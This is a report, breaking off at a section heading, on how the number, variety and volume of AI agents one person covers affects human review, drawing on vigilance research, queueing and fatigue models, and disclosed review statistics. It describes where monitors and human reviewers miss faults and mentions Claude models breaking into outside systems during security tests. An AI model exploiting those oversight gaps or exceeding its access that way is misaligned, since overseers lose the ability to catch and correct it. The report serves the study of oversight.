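# How the number and variety of systems one person covers affects human review of AI behavior

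## What a reviewer of AI systems covers, and how good review is measured

Human review of AI behavior means checking what an AI system has done or is about to do, and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. Much of this work now concerns AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files or using websites. A reviewer seldom oversees only one agent. A programmer may keep several running in different windows, and a small safety team may be responsible for everything a company's agents do in a week. People who staff this work need to know whether reviewers do worse as their coverage widens. This is hard to find out, partly because coverage can widen in several ways at once.

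*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means following a system's operation and output for signs of risk. Intervention means acting on those signs by correcting an output, halting a process, or passing the case to someone else. Either can fail without the other. For example, a reviewer who recognizes a destructive command a minute after it ran has monitored well but is too late to stop it. To monitor, the reviewer has to receive the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs the authority and skill to act, and an action with acceptable drawbacks must still be available.

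### The people who do it

Software developers are probably the largest group of reviewers. They decide whether a coding agent may run a command when it asks permission, and afterwards they read the code it wrote. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use these agents and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Some developers had adopted shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same technology company as the researchers, and interviews cannot measure how many faults anyone let through. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the developer who is supposed to stop the agent also wants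 the task finished, which makes oversight harder.

Staff at AI companies read transcripts, the records of what an agent read, wrote and did. An automatic monitor, typically another language model, usually flags suspicious transcripts first, and some of those go to a person, a step known as escalation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a model scan the chats for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

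Red teamers attack a system to find its faults. Their coverage is easier to count by subject than by system. For example, in a two-week pilot for Anthropic, the safety organization Apollo Research inserted three sets of synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The sets covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

Incident investigators work backwards from a suspected failure and often have to search far more material than anyone could read. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A set of transcripts it had overlooked contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing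 else as severe.

Finally, remote assistants for driverless cars give advice when a car signals that it cannot resolve a situation. They have the least time of all these reviewers.

### Number, diversity and volume

A reviewer's span of coverage is everything assigned to them. It has three dimensions: the number of systems, how different the systems are from one another (diversity), and how many items the reviewer must judge in a given time (volume).

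Suppose a reviewer reads 100 transcripts a day from a single coding agent. If those transcripts instead come equally from five copies of that agent, the number of systems rises from one to five, while diversity stays at zero and volume stays at 100 transcripts a day. Replacing the copies with five agents that do quite different jobs increases diversity without changing the number of systems or the volume. If those five agents then produce 200 transcripts a day, only the volume increases.

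Diversity needs a formula if anyone is to compare one assignment with another. Sort the systems into kinds, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the share of the total that belongs to each kind. Then

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

If a reviewer covers ten systems, eight of one kind and two of another, then D = 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. If the ten systems fall into five kinds with two in each, D = 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.80. D is the probability that two systems drawn at random from the assignment, with the first put back before the second is drawn, are of different kinds. Ecologists use the same quantity for the species in a habitat. D is zero when all the systems are of one kind, and with k kinds it is at most 1 − 1/k.

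The formula has weaknesses. It treats all kinds as equally different, so two coding agents from rival companies count as no more alike than a coding agent and a driverless car, unless whoever sorts them puts both agents in one kind. The score also depends on what one counts. If the two odd systems in the 0.32 example produce half of all the transcripts, diversity counted by transcripts is 0.50, which is closer to the reviewer's daily experience.

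In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to identify four requirements for effective oversight of agents: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, control over its behavior, and timely intervention. Even if the amount of work stayed the same, covering more kinds of systems would probably strain knowledge first, because a reviewer has to learn separately how each kind of system behaves and fails. This is an inference that their fieldwork did not test.

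Volume is the easiest of the three to reason about. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, sets out the constraint as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time one output takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. A reviewer with six usable hours a day can give 120 items three minutes each. With 240 items, either each gets a minute and a half or half of them wait. Neither the number of systems nor their diversity appears in the inequality. They could still act through L, if a reviewer needs longer to find their bearings in an unfamiliar system, or they could cause mistakes even where the time suffices. A study that adds systems and lets the time per item shrink cannot tell these apart.

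A person covering the same number of systems may review a handful of decisions an hour or a great many, depending on how they work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who usually runs three or four coding sessions in parallel. An automatic check replaces his approval, and he looks in when he needs to. For work that affects other teams, he switches the check off and reviews each step himself.

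### Misses, false alarms and what lies behind them

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the framework psychologists use for judgments on uncertain evidence. Its starting point is a count of four outcomes. Here is an invented reviewer with 1,000 transcripts, ten of them faulty:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
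|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty transcript | 8 (caught) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Sound transcript | 50 (false alarms) | 940 (rightly passed) | 990 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

The reviewer misses 20% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5.1% of the sound transcripts. Because faults are rare, only 8 of the 58 flags, about one in seven, are right.

These numbers depend on two separate properties of the reviewer. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before flagging an item. The standard way to estimate them is to convert each rate to a position on the normal curve, written z. Sensitivity, or d′, is z(share of faults caught) minus z(false-alarm rate), here 0.84 − (−1.64) = 2.48. A d′ of zero would mean guessing. The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, here 0.40. A positive c means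 the reviewer leans towards letting things through.

If the same person, with the same d′ of 2.48, demanded more evidence before flagging a transcript, they might flag only six or seven sound transcripts instead of 50, but they would miss five faults instead of two. Their ability to tell faulty transcripts from sound ones would not have changed. Reviewers with too much to cover may miss more faults because the items have become harder for them to tell apart, or because every flag creates work and they have started to demand more evidence before flagging. Instructions or incentives might reverse the second problem, but they will do little for reviewers who can't tell the items apart.

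Automatic reviewers face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a check that screens a coding agent's commands in two stages. The company told the first stage to err on the side of blocking, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands while letting through 6.6% of a small set of real commands that had overstepped what the user wanted. With a second stage to reconsider whatever the first had flagged, the false alarms fell to 0.4% and the misses rose to 17%. (The second stage also reasons at greater length, so this is not purely a change of criterion.)

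### Why the approval rate is a poor guide

Many tools record how often people approve, but approval rate is a poor measure of review quality. The reviewer in the table, who caught eight of the ten faults, approves 94.2% of transcripts. Someone who flagged 58 transcripts at random would have the same approval rate but would catch, on average, fewer than one fault. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide, since someone who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the reviewer in the table.

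Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that users click by reflex, but it might equally mean that nearly all the commands were fine. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully, though the plans may also be worse than the commands.

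In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic published the result while announcing a product that automates approvals, so the exact figure may not apply to a developer guarding a live database. The company also didn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognize the danger or had stopped wanting to refuse anything. Even so, such a low refusal rate makes it unlikely that a 97% approval rate reflects careful reading.

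The swapped command is an example of a seeded fault, a known fault placed among real items to see whether reviewers catch it. Without seeding, or a slow second look at a sample of what the first reviewer passed, nobody knows how many faults the reviewer missed. But planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones, and estimating the catch rate precisely takes many of them. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. A manager who seeded ten faults before widening someone's coverage and ten after could easily overlook a doubling of the misses.

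### Delay and agreement

Delay is the time between an event and the reviewer's verdict on it. Many actions can be undone only for a while, so a correct verdict can come too late for anyone to intervene. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents dated from January 2026, but the company didn't find the overlooked transcripts until August. A reviewer with too much to cover can stay accurate by letting the queue grow, so a study that measures errors but not waiting time may miss the harm.

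Where no one knows the right answer, it is useful to measure how often two reviewers agree when they judge the same items independently. The raw percentage is misleadingly high when flags are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 5.8% of items at random will agree 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Two reviewers with that same flag rate who agree on 95% of items have a kappa of only about 0.54.

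Two reviews can agree and both be wrong, and disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. In the experiment with the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. We can tell that the testers missed more than the check did only because every command was dangerous. Outside an experiment, it may take some time to find out which review was right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes people who reviewed training environments (the practice tasks from which a model learns) that automatic monitors had flagged. In some cases they dismissed the flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

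### A growing load, and the question it raises

The number of AI agents is growing faster than the number of people who can check them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research and are arguing for mandatory disclosure. The companies disclosed these figures voluntarily and measured them in different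 ways, but the figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that people review very little of what agents do.

Commercial pressure also discourages human review, because every check looks like a delay to remove. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. By spring 2026, Anthropic was also producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and in April it froze changes to the environments for about a month.

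*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes a failure called "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, and scrutiny weakens while formal approvals continue. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests, disengage and eventually lose the skill to judge. Reid and colleagues want organizations to set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and to slow the system, pause less important agents or add people when the load exceeds it. They would track how long queued items have waited, approvals per hour, time spent on each item and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. Their account is mainly about volume, and it leaves open whether a reviewer with a manageable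 number of items would do worse if the items came from twelve systems instead of two.

The main question is whether a reviewer who judges the same items, with the same time for each, misses more faults, raises more false alarms or takes longer to reach an item when the items come from more systems or from less similar ones. Employers do not hold the time per item constant, so a second question for staffing is how much of the damage from wide coverage is due to volume alone.

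Few studies have examined either question directly in people who review AI. Theoretical models of limited attention can be used to predict effects under stated assumptions. Laboratory experiments have established two effects that any comparison must allow for: the vigilance decrement (detection falls as a person keeps watching for rare events) and the prevalence effect (people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare). In other experiments, one person supervises several machines. These experiments can assign coverage at random, but they often use volunteers doing simplified tasks. Records from auditors, patent examiners and content moderators capture real professional judgment under varying loads, but employers did not assign the work at random, so a busy auditor may differ from an idle one in more than workload. Data on people who oversee AI agents are the most relevant, but they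 seldom include coverage. For example, Anthropic broke down its testers' results by session length but not by how many agents each tester was running.

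## Theoretical models of a reviewer with limited attention

Engineers, economists and computer scientists have modeled a person with more to supervise than they can attend to at once. These models have explicit assumptions, so we can use them to work out whether wider coverage should cause misses or delays, and whether the number of systems, their diversity or the volume of work would be responsible, though the models are not evidence about real reviewers.

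### Fan-out

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can supervise from how long each machine runs alone and how long it then needs attention. They call this number fan-out. Suppose an AI agent runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of someone's time. Its cycle lasts 12 minutes and occupies the person for 2 of them, so the person can serve 12/2 = 6 agents in turn and return to the first just as it stops. The usual formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*:

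FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with that agent. In the example, one person can handle 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents, because five run while the person deals with the sixth.

This is optimistic, since it assumes that two agents never need help at the same moment and that the person always notices at once. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, discuss a version that adds waiting time, WT:

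FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait during an interaction, in a queue behind other machines, or because its supervisor has lost track of what it is doing. If these waits add up to 2 minutes per cycle, the fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 3.5. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that waits caused by the operator losing track reduced predicted capacity by 36%, even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions.

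Adding systems may also make each interaction longer. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), split interaction time into four parts: looking over all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. They expected that looking over the robots would take longer when there were more of them, and that recalling what one was doing would take longer when their situations were more diverse. Number and diversity therefore have separate effects, which is rare in these models.

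Some invented figures show how much this could matter. If the supervisor needs 12 seconds per assigned agent to look them over, interaction time becomes 2 + 0.2N minutes for N agents, and the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to about 4.5. If the agents are also so different that the supervisor needs an extra minute to recall what each was doing, fan-out falls to about 3.7.

Neglect time was the hardest part to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed a simulated robot at random and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long people left robots alone, because people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot to sort out a small problem. Crandall and Cummings also found that neglect time depended on the supervisor's load, with their 12 participants interrupting robots sooner when they had only a few. None of the four estimation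 methods Crandall and Cummings compared consistently predicted the number of robots at which performance peaked.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can run by itself and how long its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. The further the supervisor's estimate is from the truth, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit.

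In the example, a nervous supervisor who checks each agent after 4 minutes can handle only 4/2 + 1 = 3 agents. A supervisor who trusts each agent for 20 minutes can cover 20/2 + 1 = 11, but on average only 6 of them are doing useful work, and the other five are stuck or going wrong. This is because each agent stops making progress after 10 minutes, so, counting the 2 minutes of attention, it is useful for only 12 minutes of every 22, and 11 × 12/22 = 6.

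Perkins and colleagues tested the new formula against the two most common older ones. Both older formulas gave numbers that were too high, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the new formula again did better in a different test setting. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), which is based on three experiments, adds that people can supervise more robots by handling them in groups, but can then observe and direct each one less well.

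*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports one contrary result. In its simulations, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as fan-out, and its size depended partly on the order in which the human served the robots. A simulated supervisor can follow a schedule perfectly, which may explain why these teams were larger than the ones real people managed.

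The main weakness of fan-out for reviewing AI agents is that it measures how many machines stay usefully busy but doesn't account for faults that the supervisor looks at and misses. Neglect time is also hard to define for an agent that can do damage while it appears to be working normally. If an agent starts editing the wrong files after four minutes but first asks for attention after ten, the safe neglect time is four minutes. A company that calculated fan-out from the time between requests would use ten minutes and give each reviewer too many agents.

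### How long items wait

Queueing theory deals with finished items that pile up for review. Take a reviewer who can clear 10 items an hour. If 8 items arrive per hour, the average item takes 30 minutes from arrival to verdict. If 9.5 arrive, it takes 2 hours. The formula is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of items the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. 1/(10 − 8) is half an hour, and 1/(10 − 9.5) is two hours. Arrivals have risen by 19% and the delay has quadrupled.

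Both loads satisfy the constraint from *Flow-by-Flow* that volume times review time must not exceed the time available, since 9.5 items at six minutes each take 57 minutes of every hour. The delay arises because items sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for later.

The calculation assumes that a single reviewer takes items in order of arrival and never rests, hurries or drops one. It also assumes that items arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The figures are long-run averages, so a reviewer who began every morning with an empty queue would not reach the two-hour average within one shift.

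Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before review begins:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. With exponential review times c² is 1, so the wait at 9.5 arrivals an hour is 19 × 1 × 6 = 114 minutes, plus 6 minutes for the review.

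Diversity can affect the wait through c². If every item takes exactly six minutes, the wait at 9.5 arrivals an hour is 57 minutes. If half the items take two minutes and half take ten, the wait is about 82 minutes, although the total work is the same. But c² depends on how much review times differ, which is only loosely related to how different the systems are. One coding agent may produce both trivial and very long transcripts, while ten unrelated systems might all produce items that take six minutes.

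In this model, the number of systems affects delay only by changing how many items arrive per hour. Eight items an hour cause the same delay whether they come from one agent or forty. In practice, each new agent usually brings new items, and Reid and colleagues note that the activity to oversee compounds with the number of agents. If every agent sends two items an hour, four agents produce the 30-minute delay. A fifth brings arrivals to 10 an hour, and the queue then grows without limit.

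Real reviewers would probably respond to a long queue by checking less, and Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational. Their reviewer glances at an item and estimates the probability that it contains an error. Each further minute of checking removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, but it also delays everything else in the queue. The best policy is to keep checking until the remaining risk falls to

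π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the delay caused by another unit of checking, κ is how quickly checking removes risk, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. Items that start below π* get no check at all.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, which uses parameters chosen for illustration, risky items become more common, the queue gets longer, and π* rises from about 11% to 33%. An item that initially has a 50% chance of being wrong then gets only about a quarter of the checking it got before, and goes out with a 33% chance of error instead of 11%. The reviewer would seem to an outside observer to have lost sensitivity, because they now pass faults they would have found with more time, but their skill, κ, has not changed. Telling this reviewer to be more careful would do little good unless someone also shortened the queue.

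The model has no term for the variety of systems a reviewer covers, but κ is a natural place to account for it. If unfamiliar systems made a reviewer half as effective per minute, π* would double for the same cost of delay.

### A reviewer who tires

So far the reviewer has been as good at the end of the day as at the start. *Flow-by-Flow* distinguishes a maximum capacity from an effective capacity that can fall with fatigue or overload. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives this idea a definite form. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous item depends on ℓ, the number of items they have reviewed:

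r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Up to capacity C the reviewer catches everything. Each item beyond that lowers the probability by 0.02, until it reaches a floor of 0.2.

With C = 25, r is 1 for the first 25 items, declines over the next 40, and stays at its floor for the last 35. If one fault is equally likely to be anywhere among the 100 items, the chance of catching it is the average of r over all positions, which is (25 + 23.6 + 7)/100, or about 56%. If two reviewers take 50 items each, the same calculation gives 87%.

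The whole gain comes from each person reviewing fewer items, not from covering fewer systems, since the model gives 56% whether the 100 items come from one system or from fifty. If a night's rest resets the count, one person who reviews 50 items on each of two days does as well as two people who each review 50 on the same day.

Turan uses the curve to ask how many actions an automatic check should escalate to a person. The data are 125 coding-agent actions, weighted towards difficult cases and labeled by Turan as safe, needing approval, or forbidden. A set of rules and a language model score each action for risk, and every action above a threshold goes to the reviewer. If the threshold is high, dangerous actions run without review. If it is low, the reviewer tires and approves them. These are the results:

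| Reviewer capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions helps only if the automatic check is better than chance. If the extra actions sent to the reviewer were as likely to be dangerous as the rest, sending more would always catch more dangerous actions in total, because even a tired reviewer would catch a fifth of them. Escalating everything does harm here because the lowest-scoring actions are mostly safe, and reviewing them leaves less attention for the dangerous ones.

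Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is assumed, not measured. The result that reviewing every action is worse than reviewing some follows from that assumption and from the scores on this one small set of actions. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

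Other researchers have modeled tired or busy experts in "learning to defer", which trains a system to decide which cases an AI handles and which go to a person. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) present FALCON, a method that tracks how many cases the person has handled. Their simulated experts first warm up and then tire along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%.

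Accounting for fatigue helped most when the expert tired quickly. On a standard set of images, the researchers averaged accuracy over all possible ways of dividing the work between the AI and the expert. When the expert stayed accurate throughout, FALCON scored 79.6%, compared with 78.8% for the best method that ignored fatigue. When the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images, FALCON scored 72.4%, compared with 67.4% for the best alternative.

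Zhang and colleagues also tried one fatigue curve measured in real people, which Cowley and Gale had published in 1997. The rate at which radiologists made correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read in a row, a much slower decline than Turan assumed. If the rate falls steadily, one radiologist who reads all 100 averages 72%, and two who read 50 each average 75%. Splitting the work therefore gains 3 percentage points, compared with 31 under Turan's assumptions. Reviewers of agent transcripts may tire faster or slower than radiologists, but the value of hiring a second reviewer depends almost entirely on the shape of the fatigue curve, which Turan had to guess.

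DeCCaF, the method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), focuses on which expert should get each case and does not model fatigue. It learns from past decisions how likely each expert is to be right about a given case, then assigns cases to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

This gives diversity a clear cost. Suppose one reviewer judges 90% of coding-agent transcripts correctly but only 70% of transcripts from agents that browse the web, and a colleague is the reverse. With 50 transcripts of each kind, they get 90% right if each takes their stronger kind and 80% right if they split both kinds evenly. Specialization works less well when the supply is uneven. If 80 of the 100 transcripts come from coding agents and neither reviewer can take more than 50, the browsing specialist has to take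 30 coding transcripts, and the best possible result is 84%. (These figures are invented.)

### When monitoring gets noisier

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) presents an economic model in which the designer of a team of AI agents cannot see what each agent does and has to rely on a noisy measure of the team's total output. The variance of the noise is G(n)σ², where n is the number of agents and σ² is the basic uncertainty of measurement. Ray assumes that G grows faster than n because coordination and learning among agents make a larger team harder to assess. The designer rewards the agents according to this measure, so more noise makes the rewards less effective. Beyond some team size, adding another agent therefore makes the designer worse off.

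If G(n) is proportional to n², the best team size is inversely proportional to the measurement uncertainty σ. When σ doubles, the designer should halve the team and leave the agents' incentives unchanged.

Ray then adds a supervisor, who may be an AI system. The supervisor can spend effort m to reduce the variance to G(n)σ²/m and, when the reward is fixed, chooses an effort proportional to the square root of G(n). If G(n) is again proportional to n², doubling the team would quadruple the variance without extra effort. The supervisor works twice as hard, but the variance still doubles. A manager who saw only the extra effort might think that monitoring had kept up.

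In Ray's model, measurement gets less accurate as the number of agents grows, but the effect is steep because of the assumption about G. If the agents' measurement errors were independent, the variance of the total would grow only in proportion to n, and Ray's equations would give no upper limit on team size. Ray also assumes identical agents, which leaves out diversity, and measures total output, which can look fine when one agent has done something disastrous. Ray also concludes that the best supervisors should oversee the best agents. This makes sense for maximizing output, but a safety team would probably want its best reviewers on the agents most likely to do harm.

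### The case for breadth

In these models, a reviewer learns nothing from one system that helps with another. But a person who covers several systems can notice patterns that aren't visible in any one of them. If five agents each make the same unusual network request once in a week, a reviewer who covers all five would see it five times, while five separate reviewers would each see it once and might dismiss it as an oddity.

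Comparison also shows what normal behavior looks like. Suppose a reviewer who knew exactly what was normal would have a sensitivity, d′, of 2.5. If they have to work out what is normal from n similar agents, and all of the agents vary by the same amount, then

d′ = 2.5 / √(1 + 1/n)

With one agent for comparison, d′ is 1.77. It rises to 2.24 with four and 2.37 with nine, so most of the benefit comes from the first few agents.

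A reviewer could instead compare an agent with its own past, which requires no extra systems. But an agent that has misbehaved since its first day looks normal against its own record. Comparing it with other agents would reveal the problem if they do similar work and do not share the fault. As the systems become less alike, their differences become less useful for finding faults. The argument therefore supports covering several similar systems much more strongly than covering a wide mixture.

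Covering few systems may also have drawbacks. Crandall and Cummings observed that people with few robots tended to micromanage them, while people with more robots paid more attention to overall strategy but became worse at choosing which robot to help next. In auditing, the equilibrium argument is that partners take on clients only until one more would harm their work, so busy partners need not do worse.

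### What the models predict for one assignment

The models can be compared using the case of a reviewer who reads 100 transcripts a day from one agent. In one variation, the 100 transcripts come from five copies of that agent. In another, they come from five different agents instead of copies. In a third, the original agent produces 200 transcripts a day.

| Model | Five copies instead of one agent | Five different agents instead of five copies | 200 transcripts instead of 100 |
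|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out, with interaction time in four parts | More time choosing where to look | More time recalling each agent's task | Agents need attention more often, so the reviewer can cover fewer |
| Queue | No change | Longer waits if review times vary more | Much longer waits and less checking |
| Fatigue curve | No change | No change | More misses |
| Assignment by expertise | No change | More errors on the kinds the reviewer knows less well | No change until the reviewer reaches their limit |
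| Noisy monitoring | Noisier measurement | Outside the model | Outside the model |
| Comparison between systems | Better detection | Most of that gain disappears | No direct effect |

The best-supported prediction is about volume. In every model that includes it, more volume reduces how much one person can cover, lengthens waits or causes misses, unless the reviewer has time to spare. With Turan's curve and C = 25, doubling the load from 100 to 200 transcripts lowers the chance of catching a randomly placed fault from 56% to 38%.

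The models differ on how the number of systems affects review. Extra copies of the same agent take up the reviewer's time in the fan-out model, make measurement noisier in Ray's model, help a reviewer who compares systems, and have no effect in the other models. Diversity is harmful in every model where it has an effect, but the fatigue models leave it out by assumption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every case as equally tiring, although harder cases demand more of a person.

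If each transcript from an unfamiliar mixture of agents tired the reviewer as much as one and a half ordinary transcripts, the chance of catching a fault among 100 transcripts in Turan's model would fall from 56% to about 44%, with no change in the number of transcripts. The factor of one and a half is invented. Measuring the real factor would take an experiment in which people judge equal numbers of items from one kind of system and from several.

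## Laboratory experiments on long watches, rare faults and mixed searches

Turan had to guess the shape of the fatigue curve, but since the 1940s psychologists have measured how detection changes over a long watch. During the Second World War, trained British radar operators searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran it in the laboratory.

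In Mackworth's clock test, servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps, about one per second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double jump, which happened at irregular intervals about 12 times in each half-hour, or in about 0.7% of movements. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same kind of decline, known as the vigilance decrement. Most of these declines were complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove Mackworth's decrement, while urging people to be especially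 attentive had no effect.

The number of clocks, their variety and the pace did not change during a watch, so wider coverage would produce this effect only if it made a reviewer's unbroken watch longer.

The clock test also shows each double jump only for a moment, while a transcript stays available to reread. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast with medical screening, where the image stays in view until the reader moves on. By 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detections do not decline over a watch when the signals stay visible. The decrement should therefore matter more to someone watching an agent run live than to someone reading yesterday's transcripts, though a tired reader can still skim.

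### What makes the decline larger or smaller

Event rate, the number of items per minute whether faulty or sound, has one of the strongest effects on performance. At a faster pace, people detect fewer faults and their performance usually falls more steeply over time. This happens even when the share of faulty items stays constant, so the effect comes from the volume of items.

Memory load also affects detection. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman played people a series of sounds. One group listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so they could judge each sound on its own. Another group listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Detections fell in both groups, but sensitivity fell only in the group that relied on memory, and only when the sounds came 30 times a minute instead of 15.

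See and colleagues tested the pattern more widely in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, which Klein and Feltmate summarize. For each condition they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last part of the watch by a measure of its statistical spread. The average was 0.71, conventionally a medium to large effect. These are the averages by type of task, with the number of conditions in brackets:

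| What people judged | Slow pace | Fast pace |
|---|---|---|
| Sights or sounds, standard present | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Sights or sounds, standard remembered | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Letters or digits, standard present | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Letters or digits, standard remembered | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

A faster pace made the decline worse in two of the four rows. The bottom row is the closest to transcript review, because a reviewer compares text with a remembered idea of what the agent should be doing, but it rests on only eight conditions. Transcript review is also much slower. Parasuraman's analysis placed the risk of decline at one item every 2.5 seconds or faster, while a reviewer might spend three minutes on each transcript.

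Experiments on the number of displays are the closest test of how many systems one person can watch, and their results conflict. Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found a much worse decrement, which began with the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decrement over several hours.

*Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) describes an experiment in which two groups of 12 people watched a simulated air-defense screen for three hours at a time. The screen showed six aircraft symbols, and now and then the letter G on one of them changed to F for 20 seconds. People detected virtually every change, but they responded more slowly as the session went on. Adams concluded that this decline probably mattered little in practice for most systems of this kind.

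Adams's signals lasted much longer than those in traditional vigilance tasks, so the contrast with Jerison may have little to do with the number of displays. A small decrement can also be misleading, because people who are overloaded from the first minute have less room to get worse. Adams listed two of Jerison's 1957 experiments among those where performance had not declined. For staffing, the overall share of faults missed matters more than how steeply it rises during a shift. The National Academies note that in the experiments with 6 to 36 sources, the decrement was small but people still missed signals.

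### Whether people see less, flag less or drift away

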